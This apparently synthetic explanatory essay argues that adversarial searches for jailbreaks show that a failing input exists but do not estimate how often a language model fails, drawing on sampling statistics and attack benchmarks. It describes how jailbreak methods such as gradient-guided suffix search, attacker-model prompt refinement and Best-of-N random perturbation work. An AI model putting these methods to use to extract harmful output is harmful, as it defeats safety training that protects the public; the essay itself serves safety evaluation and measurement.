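# Why adversarial input search does not yield failure-rate estimates for language models

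## Two questions: whether a failing input exists, and how often the model fails

A language model is a program that continues a prompt one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one, appends it, and repeats until the response is complete. Companies that offer language models to the public train them to refuse some requests and avoid some kinds of answer, such as instructions for making a poison. Before release, they test how well the training worked.

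One way to test a language model is adversarial input search, which is any procedure that changes inputs step by step to make failure more likely, regardless of how often those inputs would occur naturally. The best-known inputs found this way are jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to answer a request it would otherwise refuse. A successful search shows that a failing input exists. Another way is to estimate the failure rate, which is the probability that the model fails when its input comes from a stated source and it responds as it would in use.

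The two results are easy to confuse, partly because researchers report both as percentages. A search usually yields an attack success rate, the share of an attacker's goals or attempts judged successful, which can look like a frequency of failure. But a model can have a failing input that no user will ever type. If enough people use a model, it can also fail every day even though no search has found a failing input.

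### What a failure rate is made of

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, give the definition in its barest form. Let M be the model, D an input distribution (the stated probabilities with which different inputs reach the model) and C a test that returns 1 when an output counts as a failure and 0 otherwise. The failure rate is then

Pr[C(M(x)) = 1], with x ∼ D,

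where x ∼ D means that the input x comes at random from D. The number belongs to all three ingredients together. Someone who quotes a failure rate for a model and leaves out D has not yet said anything definite.

Wu and Hilton, at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), chose artificial distributions so that they could write D down exactly: strings of hexadecimal characters, scraps of Python code that end in a colon, and jumbled English words, with every token independent of the others. Their C checked whether one particular token was the model's top choice. *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, ARC's post on the same research, concedes that this test is unrealistic, since a developer worried about a single token could simply filter it out. It adds that C can be much more complex. For example, C could pass code the model writes to GPT-4, ask whether it contains bugs, and count a "yes"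 as a failure.

For harmful answers, C is normally a judge, which can be a person, a rule or another model that decides whether a response counts as harmful. Judges make mistakes, and these affect the estimated failure rate. *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) compared six automatic judges with the majority vote of three expert annotators on 100 prompts and responses. GPT-4 agreed with the experts 88% of the time. Llama Guard, a free classifier, agreed 76% of the time and missed 47% of the jailbreaks.

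The input in the formula is random, and usually so is the output, because deployed models tend to pick each token at random according to the computed probabilities. Wu and Hilton removed the randomness in the output by running their models at temperature 0, where the model always takes the most probable token, so a given input either always fails or never does. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, instead held the prompt fixed and let the output vary. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, draw the same contrast between their own work, which follows Wu and Hilton's setting, and that of Angell's group.

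The second source of chance matters in practice. Angell and colleagues gave five safety-trained models 313 harmful requests from the public test set StrongREJECT, without jailbreaks. When each model gave one response per request, always choosing the most probable token, Llama-3.1-8B answered harmfully on 1.6% of the requests. When it gave 10,000 randomly sampled responses per request, at least one response was harmful for 74.0% of the requests. For Phi-4, the two figures were 1.0% and 27.1%. Qwen2.5-7B matched Llama-3.1-8B on the single response, but its figure after 10,000 responses was ten percentage points lower.

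Each percentage is the share of requests that went wrong at least once in 10,000 attempts, and the requests come from a collection of harmful questions rather than real traffic, so none of these percentages is a failure rate. They do show that when a model refuses a prompt, the refusal is often one sample from a distribution that also contains harmful answers.

How often a model fails also depends on the exact wording of the input. The same researchers had another model, Grok-3, reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without telling it to make them more effective. For one request, Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful answer was about 5 in a trillion with the original wording and 0.0015 with the worst of the 25 rewordings. The first figure is too small to check by counting harmful answers, so its exponent is uncertain, but rewording produced shifts of several orders of magnitude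 across the set. Angell and colleagues conclude that the estimate for a single query is a poor guide to how a model will behave in deployment.

### Averages, maxima and the chance of at least one failure

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, a study that predicts failures at large scale from small samples, supply names for the quantities that this picture requires. The basic one is the elicitation probability: the probability that one fixed input x produces the failure when the model samples its output. Call it p(x). The failure rate is the average of p(x) over the input distribution, or, as a sum over all possible inputs,

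failure rate = Σ D(x) · p(x),

where D(x) is the probability that x is the input that arrives.

An average is only one way to summarise how p(x) varies from input to input. Jones and colleagues use three others:

- Worst-query risk is the largest elicitation probability among n inputs drawn from D.
- The share of inputs above a threshold, which they call behavior frequency, is the fraction of D on which p(x) exceeds a chosen value, such as 0.5. It picks out inputs that fail routinely.
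- Aggregate risk is the probability of at least one failure when each of n inputs gets one response: 1 − (1 − p(x₁))(1 − p(x₂)) … (1 − p(xₙ)).

At temperature 0, some of these quantities are equal. Every p(x) is 0 or 1, so the failure rate equals the share of inputs whose p(x) is above any given threshold between 0 and 1. When outputs vary, these quantities can differ widely, as two invented models show.

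Suppose users send a model only 1,000 different queries, all equally common. Model A has an elicitation probability of 0.5 on one of them and 0.00001 on the other 999. Model B has an elicitation probability of 0.0005 on every query.

| Quantity | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate | 0.00051 | 0.0005 |
| Largest elicitation probability | 0.5 | 0.0005 |
| Share of queries above 0.1 | 0.1% | 0 |
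| Share of queries above 0.0001 | 0.1% | 100% |
| Aggregate risk, each query asked once | 0.50 | 0.39 |

The two models' failure rates are nearly equal, but their maxima differ by a factor of a thousand. Which model looks worse on the share of queries above a threshold depends on the threshold chosen. A search that always found the worst query would return 0.5 for A and 0.0005 for B. Anyone who read those results as frequencies would wrongly conclude that A is a thousand times more dangerous in ordinary use.

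The gap between the aggregate risks depends on each query arriving exactly once. If 1,000 requests instead arrive independently at random, some queries repeat and others never turn up, and the probability of at least one failure becomes 1 − (1 − r)^1000, where r is the failure rate. That gives 0.40 for A and 0.39 for B. In this case, the probability depends only on the failure rate and the number of requests.

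The maximum is still useful. Suppose word of A's bad query spreads, and the query grows from a thousandth of the traffic to a tenth. A's failure rate rises a hundredfold, to about 0.05, while B's stays the same. Or suppose one person knows the bad query and asks it ten times. That person gets at least one failure from A with probability 0.999. Asking B any query ten times produces a failure with probability 0.005. Someone who fears a determined attacker has good reason to prefer B, but the failure rate under the original D does not show this difference between the models.

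Worst-query risk also differs from the target of a search. Both are maxima, but worst-query risk depends on D. Ten random requests to model A include the bad query only about 1% of the time, so the worst-query risk for ten requests is nearly always 0.00001. A search need not sample from D, so it can test the bad query directly, or a string outside the 1,000.

### Measuring the rate by sampling

The direct way to measure a failure rate is to draw inputs from D, let the model respond as it does in use, and count the failures. This method, called naive sampling, needs no access to the model's internals, and the share of failures it yields is right on average. Wu and Hilton observe that n samples are enough when the failure probability exceeds roughly 1/n. When the probability is much smaller, the count is almost always zero, so the method cannot distinguish a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of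 10⁻²⁰.

A zero does still give an upper bound. If the true rate is r, then n independent trials all pass with probability (1 − r)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for r gives the largest rate that a clean record leaves reasonably open:

r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, a paper on small clinical trials, derives this expression for side effects that no patient in the trial suffered. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is very nearly −3, so the bound is close to 3/n, an approximation statisticians call the rule of three. No failures in 1,000 trials gives a 95% upper bound of 0.003 (the exact formula gives 0.00299). People who monitor drug safety use the rule routinely, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide to that work, warns that the absence of a side effect in a trial does not imply that the drug does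 not cause it.

If a failure has a rate of one in a million, a test of 5,000 prompts from D has about a 0.5% chance of catching it. When the testers see no failures, they can correctly claim that the rate is probably below 3/5,000, or 0.0006, which is 600 times the true rate. To claim a bound of one in a million, they would need three million trials without a failure.

Real tests are nowhere near that size. According to Jones and colleagues, evaluation sets typically contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. Over a billion requests, the failure that 5,000 prompts almost surely missed happens about a thousand times. Angell and colleagues do the sum for a smaller service, with a million queries a day, and get one harmful output a day on average. (Their footnote treats that average as if it were also the probability of at least one such output. On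 any given day that probability is about 63%.)

An accurate estimate takes more samples than a bound. To get reference values for their experiments, Wu and Hilton ran 2³² samples, about 4.3 billion, through each of their small models on each input distribution. Parulekar and Liu calculate that, at a failure probability of 10⁻⁹, this many samples gives about four expected failures and a standard error of about 48% of the probability itself. Cutting that error to 10% would take about a hundred failures, which would require about a hundred billion samples.

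The rule of three bounds the failure rate only under the distribution the trials were drawn from. If researchers wrote the test questions themselves, a test with no failures bounds the rate on questions of that kind, and users may well send other kinds. ARC gives this as one reason to care about tiny probabilities, since an event that almost never occurs under the training distribution can become common when the inputs change, whether through an adversary or through drift. Another of its reasons is the volume of inputs a deployed model handles, because some failures would be bad enough that even one over the whole deployment is too many.

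### How a search finds a failing input

Search is appealing because the tester can look for a rare failure directly instead of waiting for one to turn up. Two methods from 2023 show the main approaches, and later work has built on both.

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, introduced Greedy Coordinate Gradient. The method leaves the user's request as it is and appends a suffix, a run of tokens that the algorithm may change freely. It scores each suffix by a loss,

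L = −log Pr(target opening | request and suffix),

where the target opening is a short phrase in which the model agrees to the request. The reasoning is that a model which has begun by agreeing will usually carry on and comply. A lower loss means a more probable agreement.

There are too many possible suffixes to try them all, so the algorithm improves the current one a token at a time. It computes the gradient of the loss at each position in the suffix, which roughly predicts how much each possible replacement token would help. It shortlists the most promising replacements at every position and runs the model on a random batch of them to find the true loss for each. Then it keeps the best replacement and repeats the process. This requires the model's weights and a lot of computation. When Chao and colleagues ran the method as a comparison, they allowed 500 rounds of 512 candidates, or about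 256,000 queries for each harmful goal. Zou and colleagues also optimised a single suffix against many requests and several models at once, and the suffixes they found this way often worked on commercial systems whose weights they could not see.

Chao and colleagues instead used a second language model to do the searching, in a method they named Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement, or PAIR. The researchers give this attacker model a harmful goal and a style of persuasion, such as role-play or an appeal to authority. The attacker writes a prompt, the target model responds, and a judge marks the response as a jailbreak or not. If it is not a jailbreak, the attacker receives the prompt, the response and the mark, and uses them to write a new prompt. The target receives only the latest prompt. In the main experiments, 30 of these conversations ran in parallel for each goal, each for at most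 three rounds, so one goal used at most 90 queries. PAIR needs no access to weights, and its prompts read as ordinary language. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) presents it as a general template for red teaming, the practice of attacking a system to find its faults.

It helps to set both methods against the sum that defines the failure rate, Σ D(x) · p(x). Greedy Coordinate Gradient drives up the probability of an agreeing opening, which is a stand-in for p(x). PAIR has no numerical objective of that sort. Chao and colleagues state the task as finding a prompt P such that the judge returns 1 on a response to P, and the algorithm stops as soon as it has one. D(x) appears in neither. A string of tokens that no person would ever type scores exactly as well as the most common question in the world, provided the model reacts to it in the same way. One might hope that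 PAIR's readable prompts are at least plausible inputs, and perhaps many are. But nothing in the procedure measures how plausible. Its prompts follow the attacker model's habits and the target's earlier refusals, and neither has any fixed relation to what users send. (Importance sampling, which draws from an altered distribution and then weights each sample to correct for the alteration, puts the missing term back.)

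The searches are not very informative about p(x) either. A low loss in Greedy Coordinate Gradient means the model will probably start by agreeing, but it may not go on to give a harmful answer. PAIR stops after one success. Chao and colleagues ran their targets at temperature 0, where one response is enough to show whether a prompt works. But when a model samples its outputs, a single success is compatible with an elicitation probability of 0.9 or 0.01.

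Parulekar and Liu write that "finding one failure is not the same as estimating its probability." Jones and colleagues add that optimisation can find failures too rare ever to occur in practice, and can also miss failures that do occur, because it changed the wrong part of the input or got stuck before reaching the best one. With Model B, for example, a search that tried each of its 1,000 queries once would find no failures 61% of the time, yet the model would fail about 500 times in every million requests.

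## The mathematical argument: what one failing input implies about the failure rate

A successful search produces an input x* on which the model has failed at least once. The failure rate is the sum Σ D(x) · p(x) over all possible inputs, and x* supplies one term of that sum. Each term is a product of two probabilities, so none is negative, and the whole sum must be at least as large as any one term:

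failure rate ≥ D(x*) · p(x*).

Finding x* proves only this lower bound on the failure rate. The search could return the same x* whether the model never fails on any other input or always fails on all of them. If it never fails on them, the failure rate is exactly D(x*) · p(x*). If it always does, the failure rate is 1 − D(x*) · (1 − p(x*)), which is very close to 1 when x* is rare.

After the search, testers can measure p(x*) by sampling many fresh responses to x*. The response that ended the search doesn't count, because the search ran until it found a failure. Testers can't get D(x*) from the model or the search, because it depends on what people and programs send to the model.

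### How small the bound is

Suppose the search has found a suffix of 20 tokens, and the model has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. If D attaches 20 random tokens to a request, with every token equally likely, this particular suffix has probability

(1/50,000)²⁰ ≈ 10⁻⁹⁴.

Even if the suffix always works, it implies only that the failure rate is at least about 10⁻⁹⁴. If a service received a trillion such requests a day for the age of the universe, this suffix would appear about 5 × 10⁻⁷⁰ times on average.

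Users don't type uniformly random tokens, so a language model trained on ordinary text gives a more realistic estimate of how likely they are to write a given string. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), an audit of defences against jailbreaks, cites Alon and Kamfonas's finding that nearly 90% of the strings produced by Greedy Coordinate Gradient have a perplexity above 1,000 under a reference model. Perplexity is the inverse of the geometric mean of the probabilities the reference model gives each token. A 20-token suffix with a perplexity of 1,000 therefore has probability 1,000⁻²⁰, or 10⁻⁶⁰, which is far higher than the 10⁻⁹⁴ for uniformly random tokens but still negligible.

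However, the same calculation gives ordinary questions tiny probabilities too. A 20-token question with a perplexity of 20 has a probability of about 10⁻²⁶, yet services constantly receive questions of that length, because there are enormous numbers of them and their small probabilities add up. So the tiny bound from one suffix doesn't show that suffixes as a class contribute little to the failure rate.

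### If many suffixes work

A fair objection is that where one suffix works, many others probably do too. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) provides evidence for this. It describes 1,200 suffixes made with Greedy Coordinate Gradient for one small model, Gemma2-2B-it. The search optimised each suffix against a single harmful request, and the researchers then combined the suffixes with 741 harmful instructions to make nearly 900,000 prompts. The suffixes varied in strength, but most worked beyond the request they were made for, succeeding on at least 2% of the instructions.

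If W is the set of all inputs with working suffixes, the bound becomes

failure rate ≥ D(W) · (average of p(x) over W, weighted by D).

D(W), the total probability of the working inputs, could be large, but we can't infer it from the fact that W has many members. There are about 10⁹⁴ possible 20-token suffixes. If 10⁸⁰ of them worked, they would make up only one in 10¹⁴. If all 1,200 suffixes made for Gemma are 20 tokens long, they account for about 10⁻⁹¹ of the possibilities.

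We can't infer D(W) from the ease of the search either, because Greedy Coordinate Gradient follows the gradient instead of drawing suffixes at random. If a series of single-token changes leads from the starting suffix to a working one, the search can succeed in a few hundred rounds whether working suffixes make up 10⁻³ or 10⁻⁴⁰ of all strings.

Drawing alterations at random and counting how many work would measure the share directly. Vega, Huang and colleagues (2024) come closest to this in *Stochastic Monkeys at Play*. They altered each of 450 harmful requests 25 times at random, without any feedback from the model. Some alterations inserted a string of random characters at the start, at the end or somewhere in between. Others changed, added or deleted single characters at scattered positions. The size of each alteration was 5% of the request's length, or 10 characters for a request of 200.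 In the main experiments, the models always output the most probable token.

The automatic judge sometimes mistook a harmless response for a harmful one, so one variant marked as compliant was not always enough for a request to count as a success. The share of the request's 25 variants that the judge marked as compliant had to exceed a threshold, which the researchers set with the help of human labels. For the safety-trained Llama 3, Phi 3 and Qwen 2 models, random alteration raised the share of successful requests by up to about 11 to 21 percentage points. Changing characters at scattered positions tended to work much better than inserting strings.

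These results partly support the objection. For some harmful requests, working alterations are common enough to turn up in 25 random draws, so their share is far above 10⁻³⁰. But all the figures start from a harmful request. Estimating a failure rate would also require the share of traffic that consists of such requests and the share of those requests that contain this kind of noise. Real typing errors also aren't uniformly random. The inserted strings, which most resemble an optimised suffix, were the less effective kind of alteration. The study doesn't measure what share of possible suffixes work as well as those a gradient search finds.

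### An example with three classes of input

The following invented model shows how much a search result and a failure rate can differ. Its inputs fall into three classes, and all inputs in a class have the same elicitation probability.

| Class of input | Share of inputs | Failure probability | Contribution to the failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.999 | 10⁻⁷ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Oddly phrased | 10⁻³ | 10⁻³ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
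| With an optimised suffix | 10⁻³⁰ | 0.9 | 9 × 10⁻³¹ |
| All inputs | 1 | | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ |

The model fails about once in 900,000 requests. Oddly phrased inputs make up a thousandth of the traffic but cause 91% of the failures. A search that optimises suffixes would end up in a different class of inputs, and testers who sampled responses there would report an attack success rate of 90%.

Suppose the developer now trains the model until the suffixes stop working. The search result falls from 90% to zero, but the failure rate changes by less than one part in 10²⁴. If the developer instead fixes the model's failures on the odd phrasings, the failure rate falls by a factor of 11, to about 10⁻⁷, while the search result stays at 90%. A developer who judged both fixes by the search result alone would choose the one that makes almost no difference to ordinary users.

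The example depends heavily on the share of 10⁻³⁰. A working suffix could spread among users, as Model A's bad query could. If suffixes appeared in one request in 800,000, they would cause as many failures as everything else combined, while the search result would still be 90%.

### Why a failed search gives no upper bound

One might hope that a search that finds nothing at least shows that the failure rate is low. To see what it does show, let S be the set of inputs the search tried, and grant that the model never fails on any of them. The untested inputs have total probability 1 − D(S), and the model might fail on all of them, so

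failure rate ≤ 1 − D(S).

If the search tried ten million strings, each with a probability of at most 10⁻²⁶, then D(S) is at most 10⁻¹⁹. The upper bound, 1 − D(S), is then at least 1 − 10⁻¹⁹, which rules out almost nothing. Ten million random draws from D with no failures would have given a 95% upper bound of 3 × 10⁻⁷ by the rule of three, because random draws reach each kind of input in proportion to its share of D. The search did not choose its inputs in that proportion. In the three-class example, once the developer has fixed the failures on suffixes, a search limited to suffixes finds no failures however long it runs, even though the model still fails about once in 900,000 requests.

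A search that finds no failures would be evidence of a low failure rate if testers knew how often the search succeeds on models that do fail. Suppose it were known to find a failure at least 95% of the time whenever a model's failure rate exceeded one in a million. Then finding none would justify 95% confidence that the rate is at most one in a million, as would three million random trials without a failure. But testers would have to establish this detection rate on models with known failure rates, because it doesn't follow from the search algorithm, and it would hold only for failures similar to those tested.

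Failed attacks are weak evidence even about the worst case, which attacks are meant to explore. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) uses attacks with full access to a model to obtain only upper limits on its robustness. Only a successful attack lowers the limit. Most of the non-random defences tested in the paper had almost no robustness. Proving a lower limit requires a separate mathematical certificate, which the paper can compute only for certain defences that use randomness.

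### What it takes to get an upper bound

Exhaustive search would give the failure rate. If a model accepted only 1,000 different inputs, testers could work out p(x), the probability of failure on input x, for each one, multiply it by D(x), the probability that x occurs in use, and add up the results. But 10⁹⁴ possible suffixes are too many to try one at a time. The alternative is formal verification, which proves a statement about all cases mathematically without running each one.

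Researchers have made some progress on the smaller problem of estimating the elicitation probability p(x) of a fixed prompt. The possible responses form a tree that branches at every token, and the model assigns a probability to each branch. Searching over responses is therefore very different from searching over prompts, because anyone who finds a harmful response can multiply the token probabilities along its path to get its exact contribution to p(x).

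*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) turns a search into a proven lower bound on p(x), the probability that the model responds harmfully to prompt x. The algorithm looks for branches where the model's internal activations resemble those produced by harmful text, then adds up the probabilities of the harmful responses it finds. This total can't exceed p(x), even if the activations guide the search poorly. With a budget of 1,000 tokens, the lower bounds ranged from about 10⁻³⁴ to 10⁻⁶ in the cases where the search found a harmful response. Random sampling with the same budget found no harmful responses and gave upper bounds between about 0.04 and 0.28. For one prompt to Llama 3.2 3B at temperature 1, the lower bound was about 4 × 10⁻⁷ and the upper bound was 0.052. These bounds differ by a factor of more than 100,000, and the true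 probability could lie anywhere between them.

Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *BEAVER*, point out that a lower bound of this kind can show that a model is unsafe but never that it is safe. Their own program also keeps track of what it has not yet explored. At every step, it divides the total probability of 1 among responses that pass the test, responses that fail it and unfinished branches. This gives limits on both sides:

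failing share ≤ p(x) ≤ failing share + unfinished share.

The program always extends the most probable unfinished branch, so the gap between the limits shrinks quickly at first. The researchers tried it on five open models with 300 prompts for each of three tasks. For Qwen3-4B on prompts meant to draw out toxic text, the average lower and upper limits were 9% and 32%. A comparison method that sampled responses and stopped as soon as it could classify a prompt gave a range of 0.3% to 35%.

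The gap is still wide, with more than a fifth of the probability unfinished, even though responses were at most 32 tokens long and the program spent about two minutes on each prompt. To certify a failure probability of one in a million, the program would have to bring the unfinished share below one in a million, and the number of branches grows quickly with the length of the response. The method also needs the model's next-token probabilities, which companies don't usually release in full for commercial systems.

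Even a precise value of p(x) describes only one prompt. To measure risk across many prompts, Wadhwa and colleagues went back to random sampling. They defined a distribution that pairs ordinary test requests with adversarial instructions, drew 300 prompts from it for each task, and called a prompt risky if the program could prove a failure probability above 10%. In a test for leaked email addresses, they found with 95% confidence that at least 42% of the distribution was risky for each of the five models. The search and the proofs could not have produced that percentage without a stated distribution and random draws from it.

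### Estimating a rate without finding a failure

Every method so far has needed either a failing example or many random trials without a failure. Wu and Hilton give a theoretical case that needs neither. They imagine a model that returns the SHA-256 hash of its input, with one particular output counting as a failure. SHA-256 is a cryptographic function that converts any input into a string of 256 bits, and nobody knows how to work backwards from the output to an input.

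The function has 2²⁵⁶ possible outputs, or about 10⁷⁷. A searcher can do no better than guess, and would need around 10⁷⁷ guesses to find an input that produces the chosen output. But the probability is easy to estimate, because the function scrambles its input so thoroughly that we can treat the output as random. Each output is then equally likely, which gives an estimate of 2⁻²⁵⁶.

If D is uniform over all 10⁹⁴ of the 20-token strings described earlier, an average of about 8 × 10¹⁶ strings produce each output. There are therefore tens of quadrillions of failing inputs. Their total probability is known very accurately if the hash behaves like a random function, but nobody can produce even one of them.

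The failure rate in this case is about 10⁻⁷⁷, so an empty search doesn't mislead anyone about the danger, and the case is not evidence that searches routinely miss common failures. The case does show that finding a failing input and estimating how often failures occur are different computational problems, and that estimating can be easier. ARC takes this as a reason to develop methods that estimate a probability from the model's internal activations, for use where no failing example can be found. The estimate is unusually easy for the hash function because there is good reason to treat its output as random. There is no comparable reason for a trained language model, so any assumption about its internal randomness has to be checked against known probabilities.

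### What a failure rate implies about the worst input

The failure rate is an equally weak guide to the largest elicitation probability. Models A and B had similar failure rates but very different maxima. If the failure rate is r, the largest elicitation probability can be anything from r to 1. It can't be below r because an average can't exceed the maximum.

The failure rate r does limit how common very bad inputs can be. By Markov's inequality, inputs with an elicitation probability of t or more have a total share of at most r/t. With a failure rate of 10⁻⁶, at most two inputs in a million can fail half the time or more. This limit does not constrain inputs with zero probability under D, because the model's behavior on them does not affect the failure rate.

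A known maximum would therefore be valuable in itself. *Beyond the Worst-Case Analysis of Algorithms (Introduction)* (2020), which discusses the same choice for algorithms in general, explains that users with a good worst-case guarantee don't need to understand which inputs matter for their application.

### Measures between the average and the maximum

Before language models became the main concern, researchers faced a similar choice when testing image classifiers, which are programs that label pictures. They could use random noise, which was often too mild to reveal a classifier's weaknesses, or the worst possible small change to an image, which might almost never occur. Two groups proposed measures between these two extremes.

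Rice, Bair and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness between the worst and average case*, start from the classifier's loss, a number that grows as its answer gets worse. They draw changes to the image from a chosen distribution, raise the loss to a power q, take the average and then take the q-th root:

(average of loss^q)^(1/q).

At q = 1, this is the ordinary average. As q grows, large losses count for more, and in the limit the result is the maximum loss over the changes the distribution covers.

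*Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2022) instead ignores a small share ρ of the changes. Its measure, the ρ-essential supremum, is the smallest number u such that the loss exceeds u on at most a share ρ of the distribution. With ρ = 0.01, this is the worst loss that remains after setting aside the worst 1% of changes. Jones and colleagues use a closely related measure for language models, but they choose the threshold and measure the share of inputs above it.

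Both measures can be applied to the original three-class example, with p(x) in place of the loss:

| Measure | Setting | Result |
|---|---|---|
| q-norm | q = 1 (the failure rate) | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| q-norm | q = 2 | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| q-norm | q = 10 | 9 × 10⁻⁴ |
| q-norm | q = 100 | 0.45 |
| ρ-essential supremum | ρ = 0.01 | 10⁻⁷ |
| ρ-essential supremum | ρ = 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻³ |
| ρ-essential supremum | ρ = 10⁻³¹ | 0.9 |

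Nearly all of the result comes from the odd phrasings at q = 2 and from the suffixes by q = 10. But the result at q = 10 still depends on how common the suffixes are, and would be ten times as large if their share were 10⁻²⁰ instead of 10⁻³⁰. Likewise, the ρ-essential supremum is affected by the suffixes only if ρ is smaller than their share. Someone who knows only that a search found a suffix with an elicitation probability of 0.9 can't fill in any row of the table.

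Even the limiting cases depend somewhat on the distribution. Rice and colleagues note that if the noise follows a bell curve, the maximum is meaningless, because the worst change can lie arbitrarily far from the original image. Robey and colleagues observe that their measure at ρ = 0 can be lower than the true maximum, because it ignores any set of changes with probability zero. *Towards an Intrinsic Definition of Robustness for a Classifier* (2020) raises a related problem with test sets. If one measures how far each image must be altered to change the classifier's answer, both the average and the worst of these distances depend on which images the test set contains. Removing the worst image would probably change the worst-case figure.

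For images, researchers could settle on a plausible distribution, such as uniform noise within a small range around each picture. Prompts have no equally natural neighbourhood, so a tester who wants a measure between the average and the maximum for a language model has to decide which prompts to include and how much weight to give each one.

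## Evidence from attack benchmarks: what an attack success rate counts

To build an attack benchmark, someone collects harmful requests, typically between 50 and 400, and gives each one equal weight. Each request is a goal for the attacker. The tester runs the attack on every goal, and a judge marks the responses. The attack success rate (ASR) is usually the share of goals with at least one response marked as a success.

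*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) points out that the name "attack success rate" (ASR) is misleading because it suggests a share of attacks. Suppose a tester collects 100 responses to each of 50 requests, and the judge marks at least one response as harmful for 25 of the requests. The ASR is 50%, but the number of harmful responses could be anywhere from 25 to 2,500 out of 5,000, or 0.5% to 50%.

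If one try at goal i succeeds with probability pᵢ, and the attacker gets K independent tries at each goal, the expected ASR is

ASR after K tries = average over the goals of 1 − (1 − pᵢ)^K.

With K = 1, the attack success rate has the same form as the failure rate, except that it averages over a list of goals instead of the input distribution. With a larger K, it is the average chance of at least one success in K attempts, which grows as the attacker makes more attempts, even if the model stays the same.

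Chouldechova and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, treat an ASR as an estimate, in the way that the survival rate in a drug trial is an estimate for a wider population of patients. To say what it estimates, the tester has to state a threat model with three parts:

- a criterion for which responses really count as successes, which the judge only approximates;
- a distribution of goals, from which the list is supposed to be a sample;
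- the conditions of the attack, such as the attacker's access to the model and resources.

The tester also has to specify how individual tries combine into a result for each goal, and papers do this differently. Suppose there are two goals and two jailbreak templates, and each template works on a different goal. The ASR is 100% if the attacker may choose a template for each goal, but 50% if the same template must be used for both. Chouldechova and colleagues found both calculations in the literature under the label "Top-1". Below, "one-shot" means success judged on a single response, and "best-of-K" means success if any of K responses succeeds.

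### Comparing 0.89 with 0.31

A 2023 comparison shows how much this matters. Huang and colleagues proposed Generation Exploitation, an attack that leaves the harmful request unchanged and varies the decoding settings, such as temperature, which control how the model picks its tokens. On the 13-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2, they reported an ASR of 0.89 for their method and 0.31 for Greedy Coordinate Gradient, the suffix search, and concluded that their method was more effective.

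Chouldechova and colleagues examined how Huang's team tested the two attacks. For the suffix search, the team ran 500 rounds of optimisation on each request, then generated one response with the final suffix. For their own method, they generated eight responses at each of 49 settings, or 392 per request, and the judge assessed only the one that a scoring model rated highest. The 0.89 for their method is therefore roughly a best-of-392 success rate, while the 0.31 for the suffix search is based on a single response per request. If a model answers a request harmfully just 1% of the time, 392 responses will include at least one harmful answer with probability 0.98. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to comparing two-year survival under one treatment with three-year survival under another. A fairer test would have let the suffix search succeed with any of 392 suffixes from its 500 rounds.

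They then reran the experiment on two Llama 2 chat models with the same 100 requests. This time they drew 49 responses to every request at each of the 49 settings, to separate the effect of the setting from the effect of repetition. One-shot success stayed at about 0.2 except at the highest temperatures. Best-of-49 success rose with temperature, and also with the other settings that let less probable tokens through. The rerun partly contradicts the claim by Huang's team that some settings make a model more vulnerable on a single response.

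Best-of-49 success can rise without a rise in one-shot success because it also depends on how the chance of success is spread across requests. For example, two hypothetical settings could both have a one-shot ASR of 0.2. If the model always complies with 20 of the 100 requests and never with the other 80, repeated attempts don't help, and the best-of-49 ASR is also 0.2. If it instead complies with every request 20% of the time, the best-of-49 ASR is 0.99998. The real change was less extreme but went in this direction. At higher temperatures, the chance of success fell for many requests and rose from practically zero to slightly above zero for others. The average chance of success, which would be the failure rate on this list, hardly changed.

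Repetition also accounts for much of the apparent success of some sophisticated attacks. Chu and colleagues (2024) compared 17 jailbreak methods on eight models, allowing around 50 tries per goal, but they tried the unaltered requests only once as a baseline. On the smaller Llama 2 chat model, the baseline ASR was 0.31, the best method scored 0.88, and most scored below 0.6. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same 160 requests, unaltered, to the same model 50 times each at a temperature of 2.0, and got a best-of-50 ASR of 0.83. The two teams used different judges, so the gap between 0.83 and 0.88 means little, and the temperature was unusually high. Even so, it's hard to credit a jailbreak with a success that the attacker could have had by repeating the unaltered request.

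### How success grows with the number of tries

*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that works by repetition. A program takes a harmful request, scrambles some letters, changes capitals at random and alters a few characters, then sends the result to the model. If the answer is harmless, the program starts again from the original request. It doesn't use failed attempts to guide later ones, so it is closer to random sampling than to the searches described earlier.

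The researchers tested the leading models of 2024 on 159 requests from the public HarmBench collection. When they asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet each unaltered request once, the attack success rate was 0.6%, or one request out of 159. It rose to 41% with 100 altered versions per request and 78% with 10,000. GPT-4o reached 89% with 10,000 versions. People reviewed every response that the automatic judge had flagged, so these figures contain fewer false alarms than most.

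Each of these percentages is a correct success rate for the attack, provided the number of tries is stated. The successful prompts are also unreliable. When Hughes and colleagues sent one again, it produced a harmful response only about 20% of the time.

Putting the one-shot ASR into 1 − (1 − p)^K doesn't reliably give the ASR for K attempts, because the formula assumes that every request has the same chance of success. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 0.6% chance on every request would give 95% after 500 tries. Hughes and colleagues repeated the unaltered requests 500 times, and their figures imply an ASR of about 19%. The one-shot rate is a shaky estimate because it rests on a single success in 159 requests, but the larger problem is that some requests succeed much more easily than others. Repetition soon gets through the easy ones, and the model almost never fails on the rest.

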